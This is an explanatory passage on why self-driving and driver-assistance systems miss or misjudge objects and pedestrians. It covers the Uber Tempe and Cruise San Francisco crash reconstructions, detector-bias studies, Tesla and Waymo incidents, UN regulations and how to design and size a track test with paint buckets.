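Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path and used its assumptions about the new class instead. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no destination to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as static, and as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the SUV's path. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, a path the software never predicted.

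At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose a path to the right of the woman, whom the software had classified as a static object. She was walking towards that side, and 0.3 seconds later there was no room left to pass. The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path. It also gave the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her during that second.

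When the pause ended, the SUV could no longer stop in time within the software's braking limits. Uber had designed the system to respond in that case only by slowing gradually and sounding a warning, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h.

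Rough estimates from the recorded speeds suggest that the wrong predictions contributed more to the crash than the pause did. When the pause began, the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Braking at once within these limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, and full braking from the first instant to about 29 km/h. But 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was still about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, even with the slow build-up.

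The NTSB writes that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but its own description of the software qualifies this. The software assigned no destination to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from the person's measured speed as long as it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian. A stable label would probably have helped if it was correct, but might not have if it was wrong, because at 3.9 seconds the software had some tracking history for its "vehicle" and still predicted that it would drive along the left lane.

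The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. Uber claimed the new software would have identified the woman and braked more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019), but this is the company's own assessment of a crash its engineers had already studied in detail.

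Volvo also simulated its own braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

### San Francisco, October 2023

A driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the events and published its technical review with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

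The software classified the woman correctly for most of the sequence, and began tracking her as a pedestrian 38.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. She crossed the taxi's lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 km/h. The paths that the taxi's software had predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked them only for conflicts with the taxi's path, not with each other.

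The impact threw the woman onto the Nissan's bonnet and roof and then into the taxi's lane. Within a second, the software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. A report of occupied space ahead, without a usable label, triggered the brakes 0.25 seconds before contact. The taxi slowed by less than 1 km/h and hit her at about 30 km/h.

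Koopman attributes this last-moment braking to a presumption that the unidentified object might be a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. Exponent describes that presumption only as part of the software's response after a collision. According to Exponent, the occupied space in front of the taxi was enough to trigger braking, whatever the object was.

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided the woman if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to detect her there before requesting braking. Koopman argues that there were earlier warning signs, because the software had tracked a pedestrian stopping in a traffic lane and the Nissan hitting her. Exponent also counts the failure to anticipate her return to the lane as a contributing factor, but thinks a reasonable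 human driver would probably have hit her too.

### Why the taxi moved again

The taxi's front wheel ran over the woman, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise's software located a collision using the tracked positions of objects just before the impact. At that moment the lidars detected little more than the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the taxi, and the software registered a side impact. If it had registered a frontal collision with a person, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Instead, the software responded to the supposed side impact by having the taxi pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but the software's map had the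 lane edge wrong, so the software didn't accept the spot as a stopping place.

A side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The taxi finally stopped because its wheel sensors showed one wheel turning at a different speed from the others.

After a collision, the software treated every object except motor vehicles and similarly large objects as a vulnerable road user. Exponent therefore concludes that the wrong position contributed to the second movement and the lost "pedestrian" label did not. Koopman puts more weight on the lost track. The software had recent evidence that a car had hit a pedestrian a few feet away and that the pedestrian had then disappeared from tracking, so he argues that the taxi should have needed approval from remote staff before moving. The two explanations are compatible,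 because treating a person as a vulnerable road user doesn't protect them if the software has their position wrong.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Cruise said the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the vehicle's path.

### Which people detectors miss more often

Both collisions involved adults whom the software had detected, and individual cases don't show how often detectors fail. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the one behind CODA, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, producing 20,115 age labels. They included only people who were at least 50 pixels high and almost fully visible.

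On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. It differed by 1.19 points between men and women and by 0.44 points between people with light and dark skin, although at night the detectors missed women noticeably more often than men.

Size may account for part of the gap. A child 1.1 m tall looks 65% as tall as a 1.7 m adult at the same distance. In the two-megapixel camera of the earlier examples, the child is 50 pixels tall at 51 m and the adult at 78 m. The danger to a missed child is the same whatever the cause, but a sharper image might help with misses due to size, while the rest would need better training.

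An older comparison, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found higher miss rates for children than for adults in 82% of the methods tested, including all of the 24 best. The average difference was 0.04, presumably four percentage points. As possible reasons, the study suggests that training images contain few children, partly because children are at school when the recording cars drive around, and that children run, play and bend down more than adults do. The two studies used different methods and images, so the larger gap in the later one doesn't show that detectors have become worse.

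Tracking can magnify the effect of a gap this size. Suppose a detector finds adults in 90% of images and children in 70%, and the tracker needs three detections in five images to accept a person. If the errors are independent, an adult fails this test about 0.9% of the time and a child about 16%. The child is 19 times as likely to fail the test, though only three times as likely to be missed in a single image. The tracker will probably accept the child a little later, when the car is closer.

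In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) studied how posture and hidden body parts affect pedestrian detection. They tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of the general detector YOLOv12 on street images with labelled joints. For each attribute, they compared the share of people in each group that the detector found. Hidden joints in the lower body reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people and had the smallest differences between groups, so a carmaker doesn't necessarily have to give up accuracy to detect different groups equally well.

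A wheelchair, pushchair or bicycle can hide someone's legs, so the same weakness may affect people who use or push one. This is only an inference, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured hidden joints in general, not wheelchair users as a group. Neither of the two age studies compares wheelchair users with other people.

People lying on the road present a problem much like the bucket's. Someone lying on their back is roughly 25 cm high, lower than the bucket. At 90 m, a person lying across the lane is 43 pixels wide in the two-megapixel image but only about 6 high. A detector trained mainly on upright people has learned to predict tall, narrow boxes and may well not recognise this shape. Methods that detect anything rising from the road have a better chance of finding the person, who covers nearly four times as many pixels as the bucket.

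### Reflective clothing

Clothing that helps human drivers see someone can make automatic braking worse. Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show the movement of a walking person. Light towers provided an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing.

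Planetizen (2025), a news site about urban planning, reports that the Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy with the reflective strips, and that the Honda also hit the one in the reflective jacket. The Subaru stopped in every run but one, according to Carrier Management. In that run, with the reflective strips and 10 lux of light, it still slowed by more than 80%. One of the other two cars slowed less for the dummy in white when the road was better lit, so more light on a person evidently doesn't always improve detection.

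Kidd thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors. The experiment can't confirm this, because it measured how the cars braked, not what they detected. The Subaru's results do show that a system on sale in 2023 could handle nearly all of these outfits.

Darkness is a wider problem than clothing. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports that such braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. The effect is negligible on dark roads, although most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

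### Children as anomalies

The labels used to test a system can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues point out that Lost and Found, the stereo recordings of small obstacles, labels children as anomalies but not other people. In an anomaly test on these images, a network that correctly classifies a child as a person is scored as missing an anomaly, while one that flags the child as unfamiliar gets full credit.

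The labels make more sense for their original purpose, because Pinggera and colleagues were looking for small hazards on the road, which include small children. The confusion began when other researchers used the same images to test the detection of objects that fit no known class. Chan and colleagues' corrected version has 1,043 test images instead of 1,203, and 1,709 labelled regions instead of 1,864.

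### Treating every unknown object as a possible person

A planner could treat any unidentified object as a person until there is evidence to the contrary. In Tempe, this rule would have made the software allow for a crossing 5.2 seconds before impact, when it classed the woman as "other" and the SUV was about 100 m away. But for most of the remaining time the software classed her as a vehicle or a bicycle, so a rule for unidentified objects would not have applied. In San Francisco, the software already followed such a rule after collisions, but the taxi still moved.

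If the object is a bucket, the rule's main drawback is that the car would slow down even when the bucket isn't in its way. A car at 108 km/h covers its 90 m stopping distance in 3 seconds, and a person can walk 4.2 m in that time. The planner would therefore have to slow the car for any unidentified object within about 4 m of its path, including a bucket on the hard shoulder. In town the distance is only 2.3 m, but that would still include most of the rubbish bins along the kerb on collection day.

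For an object in the lane, the rule changes how sure the planner has to be before it brakes. With the invented costs used earlier, needless braking on an empty road costs 1 and hitting an empty bucket 5. Suppose that hitting a person costs 100,000. The probability at which braking becomes worthwhile then depends on how many unknown objects are really people:

| Share of unknown objects that are people | Average cost of hitting one | Brake if the probability that it is real exceeds |
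|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 6% |
| 1 in 500 | 205 | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 1 in 500, the car would brake for every report from the earlier example detector. Only 0.9% of those reports were real, so the car would brake needlessly 3.6 times an hour. With a truck close behind, it would brake hard for an empty bucket whenever it was more than about 10% sure that something was there, and each time there would be a 2% chance of a rear-end crash. The rule makes sense on a street full of people, but at 108 km/h on a motorway it could easily cause more injuries than it prevents.

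Uber's later change, which keeps an object's tracking history when its label changes, has a much smaller downside. In half a second, a person walking across the road 100 m away moves 16 pixels sideways in the two-megapixel image, while a bucket stays in place once the software has corrected for the car's own motion. The planner can then respond to the measured movement without treating every bucket as a pedestrian.

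Measured movement doesn't help when the person is standing still or lying down. If such a person is in the lane, the car has to avoid them just as it has to avoid a bucket. The label matters when the planner might choose to hit the object, for example because the software has classified it as an empty bucket and a truck is close behind. A rule that the car may drive into an object only after identifying it as harmless would protect the person, but the car would also stop hard more often for buckets that the software can't identify.

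After a collision, treating a bucket as a person by default has a different drawback, because the car should then stay where it is until someone has checked underneath. On a quiet street that means a delay of a few minutes, but on a motorway a stationary car is itself a serious obstacle, and Cruise designed its pull-over response to get cars out of traffic.

### An object taken for a person

Software can also mislabel a bucket as a pedestrian. If the bucket is in the lane, the mistake may help, because the car stops. But the car may then stay stopped, since a planner that would steer round a bucket with 30 cm to spare may refuse to pass a person that closely. If the bucket is beside a crossing, the car may wait as if a pedestrian were about to cross, much as Apollo's planner waited for parked bicycles.

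A driving system can mistake shop mannequins, posters and reflections in windows for people, because they look like people in the image. Measuring distance helps with posters, which are flat, but not with mannequins, which have a person's shape. Lowering the confidence threshold for pedestrians to detect more children also produces more of these false pedestrians. Each one is more disruptive than a false bucket, because the planner gives people more room and brakes for them on weaker evidence.

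To limit the waiting, a planner could stop yielding to a "pedestrian" that hasn't moved for ten seconds and creep past with a wide gap. But a real person who is unsure whether the car will stop also stands still.

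## What collisions and tests show

Investigators could work out what the software did in Tempe and San Francisco because they had the cars' logs. When a car hits debris, the only public evidence is often a dashcam video. The video directly shows the car's response, but not the trace, detection or label that "recognise" can also refer to.

### Collisions and near misses on video

Most of the cases below involve Teslas running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes using cameras while the driver watches the road. The Austin car belonged to Tesla's driverless taxi service, and Waymo also runs driverless taxis.

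| Object | System | Date | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal girder on a freeway | Tesla Model Y, FSD, version not stated | 2025 | Not stated | Hit |
| Log on a wet, foggy road | Older Tesla, FSD v14.1 Lite | August 2026 | 51 km/h | Hit |
| Fallen tree at night | Older Tesla, FSD v14.1 Lite | August 2026 | Not stated | Driver braked in time |
| Standing deer at night | Tesla Model 3, FSD, version not stated | October 2024 | Not stated | Hit |
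| Flexible plastic posts in Austin | Driverless Tesla Model Y, version not stated | August 2026 | Very slow | Pushed through |
| Exploding fireworks in San Francisco | Waymo taxis, version not stated | 4 July 2026 | Not stated | At least two drove over them |

Landymore, in *Tesla Fans Try Coast-to-Coast Self-Driving Trip, Crash Almost Immediately*, describes two Tesla enthusiasts whose car hit a girder less than 60 miles into a trip across the United States. The passenger had time to remark that something ahead looked like roadkill. The car drove over the girder without braking or steering, bounced into the air and damaged its suspension. The car's cameras very probably captured the girder, but nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the software detected it. The software may have missed it, or may have mistaken it, as the passenger did, for something low enough to drive over.

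The owner of the car that hit the log says that the car did not slow down and that he should have been paying attention. Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* argues that a human would have noticed such an obstacle from 100 feet (30 m) away. But at 51 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have only about 9 m left for braking and would also hit the log, though at a lower speed. The car's failure to brake at all is therefore better evidence of a fault than the collision.

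Williams reports in *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees* that the driver who met the fallen tree says he tried the same spot three more times, with the same result. If the car normally stopped for this tree half the time, it would fail four times in a row only about 6% of the time, so the cause was probably persistent. The car might still have braked if the driver had waited longer.

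Williams notes that these older cars have 1.2-megapixel cameras, compared with 5 megapixels in newer ones. Low resolution is unlikely to explain missing a whole tree, because a 1.2-megapixel camera with the same field of view as the two-megapixel camera in the earlier examples would show even the bucket about 28 pixels high at 23 m. Both cars also ran the Lite software, a compressed version for a computer with less memory, so these cases are weak evidence about the full version.

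In a video discussed in *Watch Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Just Flat Out Fail to See a Deer* (DeMattia, 2024), a deer stood still in the car's lane, and the headlights seemed to light it well enough. DeMattia points out that the video stops just before the impact, so the only account of what happened next is the owner's. The owner also complained of a dozen false stops a day. If that is accurate, the software was braking for obstacles that didn't exist, yet it didn't brake for the deer.

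In Austin, the software probably detected the obstacle. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* reports that the car stopped at the posts, crept forward, paused and then pushed through with passengers on board. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* adds that the car also backed up, and that a remote operator may have approved the move. The failure was therefore probably in the response, whether the planner or a person chose it. Someone who knows that the posts bend might push through them deliberately, but the car should not have entered the area behind them.

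Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the New York Times, reports that one of the Waymo taxis caught fire. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so measuring distance was not enough to keep them away from fireworks. A firework can be low enough to pass under a car, and its height does not show that it may explode, so identifying the object correctly would help more with a firework than with a bucket.

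### Obstacles in Waymo's recall filings

Waymo's recall filings can be more informative than the videos because the company can examine its own logs. But they are still the company's account, and the cars they describe have lidar.

In May 2024, a driverless Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

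- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave it "a low damage score".
- It was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby made the car keep away.

The software had detected the pole, because it gave the pole a score. The score presumably estimates how much damage a collision would do, and a planner needs that estimate to distinguish a plastic bag from a log. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and changed both the software and the map.

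NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers thinner obstacles. It describes 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, with no injuries. Waymo attributes them either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded, but does not say how many had each cause. Both explanations are plausible for a chain. At 20 m, the rows of laser points from a 128-beam lidar like the one in the debris tests are about 12 cm apart, so much of a thin chain could hang between them. Waymo says new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gives no rates.

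A car can also respond too weakly to something it has detected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on faster roads its cars may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they have detected. The following month, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reported that cars had driven into freeway construction zones at speed, possibly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

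In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone. The company then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

A day after the construction-zone incident, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. The state's spokesperson counts this among the incidents that preceded the ban, while Dnistran calls it unrelated in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. Police may have noticed a bucket or other debris long before a car can, and a car that doesn't understand their signals loses that warning.

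### Cars that avoided the object

Early footage of FSD Beta, the test version of Tesla's system, shows a car steering slightly around debris on the road. Electrek notes that the dashboard display doesn't seem to show the object. If the car was responding to the debris, the software used information that the display left out. Electrek's writer had also seen Autopilot, Tesla's older system, avoid objects, but not consistently.

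*Watch Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta V11 Avoid Various Obstacles* (Loveday, 2023) describes a YouTube creator's tests with a Model S. The car hit a narrow box on the first run and avoided it on the next two. It also avoided a wheel with its tyre, even when the wheel lay flat on the road. Repeated runs are more informative than single ones, but three are too few to estimate precisely how often the car would hit the box, because one collision in three runs is compatible with a true collision rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%.

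In Formacar's *Watch Tesla FSD avoid road obstacles in a meticulous real-world test*, conducted at 40 km/h, the system identified a piece of cardboard box and plotted a route around it, but the car didn't follow the route until the second attempt. Something similar happened with a lower box painted grey to match the asphalt. The software mistook a spare wheel standing in the road for a parked car but still steered around it. The system can therefore detect an obstacle without responding correctly, and it doesn't always need the right label to steer around one.

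More recent tests include objects that appear late. In *Tesla's FSD Is Put to the Ultimate Test*, Richman describes a run set up for 80 km/h in which a car ahead moved aside to reveal a chair. The Tesla braked hard and swerved clear, although it had touched the chair in an earlier run with a tight gap. It did worse with objects falling from a trailer. It nearly hit a dog prop, ran over cones and avoided one tyre, but the driver took over in later tyre runs. He said that the car avoided objects more easily once they had settled on the road, so a stationary paint bucket may be easier for it to avoid than a rolling one.

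Other companies' cars have also avoided obstacles. In Understanding Robots, a passenger describes a Zoox taxi in San Francisco that reversed about 30 m and went around a portable road sign blocking its lane. The passenger thought an experienced driver would have changed lanes earlier. The car plainly responded to the sign, but may have detected it late or planned badly.

### When the camera's view is poor

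NHTSA reviewed videos and material from Tesla in its inquiry into FSD in poor visibility. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed the first stage in March 2026.

Tesla's software includes a system that is meant to detect when the cameras' view gets worse and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviews, this system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of additional crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each one, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

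A missing class can't explain these failures, because every driving detector has a class for vehicles and is trained on a great many examples. Glare and dust can make an object fainter in the camera image, and a bucket in the same light would be harder to detect than a car because it is a quarter as tall. The findings therefore support the worry about relying on cameras alone, but not the argument that a detector misses objects because they aren't on its class list. They don't show how FSD handles a bucket on a clear day, or how often it detects objects despite glare.

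NHTSA suspects that it doesn't know about all the crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. Tesla concluded from its analysis that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also claimed that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare.

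The next stage covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents, according to NHTSA. In July 2026, the regulator asked Tesla for all materials connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

### What the videos leave out

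Collision videos don't show how many objects the same system avoided. Tesla says in *Article 39*, a safety file supporting its request for European approval, that owners have driven 10.5 billion km with FSD. If they met one obstacle every 3,000 km, the invented rate used earlier, they would have met 3.5 million. Even if cars and drivers together avoided 99% of them, there would have been 35,000 collisions that could have been filmed. A few clips could therefore come from a very good system or a poor one.

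Rides without incident are equally weak evidence, because at the same invented rate, someone who took 100 rides of 10 km each would have a 72% chance of never meeting an obstacle.

Company statistics cover enough collisions to avoid the problem of small numbers, but they can leave out collisions with a bucket. Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per distance with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It warns that the comparison doesn't control for weather, lighting or traffic density, and drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. Tesla's example of a low-severity collision is one that nearly triggers the airbags. Hitting an empty bucket at 108 km/h slows a 1,800 kg car by about 1 cm/s, so it almost certainly wouldn't count. A 25 kg bucket of paint could wreck the front end, but it would slow the car by only about 1.5 km/h.

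Tesla also reports more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with a pass rate above 99%. Each test was an encounter with a predefined road element, such as a traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk, so a car can pass them all without encountering a bucket.

A video may not show whether the driver or the software was in control. In Richman's account, the group joked that FSD had made a manoeuvre in the last tyre test, and the driver told them he had made it himself. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked by cones and flares in Fairfield, California, and hit a police car. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* points out that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. The car's logs could show what the system was doing.

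### What the rules require

Safety rules cover objects on the road, but often in general terms. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving systems that keep a car in its lane without further driver input, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between traffic in opposite directions. They must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and must avoid any other collision that they can avoid safely.

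A bucket in the lane fits that wording, though the requirement specifies no object size or detection distance. The regulation lists a load falling from a truck as a possible reason to ask the driver to take over. If a bucket lands 50 m ahead of a car travelling at 108 km/h, the car reaches it in 1.7 seconds, so the system has to respond before a distracted driver can.

Under the regulation, a system's maximum operating speed depends on its sensing capability and the conditions. Detection range is defined as the distance at which the system "can reliably recognise a target". Suppose a system reliably recognises buckets only up to 50 m away. With half a second of delay and braking at 5 m/s², the threshold in the regulation's definition of an imminent collision, it could stop in time from 72 km/h. If the same system recognises cars at 150 m, it could stop for a car from about 131 km/h. Whether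 it may drive at motorway speed therefore depends on whether "target" includes buckets.

Driver-assistance systems such as FSD are covered by a separate United Nations rule, Regulation 171. It states that these systems "are not designed to handle each and every situation" and that the driver is expected to remain in control. Responding to a bucket the system misses is therefore primarily the driver's responsibility. Fully automated vehicles fall under other rules, including *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval procedures and technical specifications in the European Union.

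Euro NCAP, the European consumer-testing programme, tests automatic braking mainly with dummy cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a system would brake for a bucket, though it is valuable evidence about those road users.

### A test with buckets

A useful test would start with the five-gallon bucket in white, grey and black, both upright and on its side, and add the one-gallon paint can. It should also include an invented shape of about the same size, which could not be on the system's list of object classes. If the car avoids the buckets but hits the invented shape, its training probably included buckets or something like them. Flat cardboard, a dark patch of asphalt and an empty lane would show whether the car also brakes unnecessarily.

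The car could be driven at the four speeds from the earlier examples, 50, 80, 108 and 130 km/h, in overcast daylight, towards a low sun, at night and on a wet road. In one series of runs, the bucket would be in view from at least 300 m, so that the logs record how far away the software first detects it. In another, a car ahead would change lanes and expose the bucket at 60 m. At 108 km/h, that distance is too short to stop in but just long enough to steer around the bucket. The driver would not touch the pedals or the wheel unless someone was in danger.

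To find out why a run failed, the testers need a record of each event:

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Trace | The image the network receives, after any shrinking or cropping |
| Detection | All scores and filled cells, including those below the threshold, with their distances |
| Label | The class in every image, and when it changes |
| Response | The planned path, the brake and steering commands, and anything the driver does |

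In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for maximum detection and classification distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For individual crashes, it also requested logs, annotated and unannotated video, and the planned path.

An end-to-end model may not record object detections, but engineers could replay its camera images with the bucket digitally removed and see whether the planned path changes. They would also have to edit a similar patch of bare road to check whether the model reacts to the editing itself. If removing the bucket does not change the planned path, the model was not responding to the bucket, even if the car happened to avoid it.

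The number of runs determines how much a perfect result is worth. If the true miss rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
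|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 15% |
| 300 | About 1% | About 1.6% |

A car that recognises the bucket in all 30 test runs could still fail to recognise nearly one bucket in ten. But 30 runs would be enough to expose a serious weakness, because a system that fails to recognise half the buckets has less than one chance in a billion of passing every run.

The runs also have to be varied enough to count as independent. Thirty passes at the same white bucket, in the same place on the same afternoon, mostly test one situation. If testers divide 300 runs equally among ten situations, the 1% bound applies to the average across all ten. Each situation, such as a grey bucket at night, gets only 30 runs, so its bound is still 10%. Three colours, four speeds and four kinds of light already make 48 situations, and testing each one 300 times would take 14,400 runs. Testers would do better to run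 a few trials in every situation and then concentrate on those where the bucket is detected late.

Runs on a test track can't show that needless braking is rare enough. If 300 runs of 500 m without an obstacle produce no needless braking, the car has covered only 150 km, and the true rate could still be one event per 50 km. To show that the rate is no higher than one event per 1,000 km, the car would have to drive 3,000 km on ordinary roads without needless braking.
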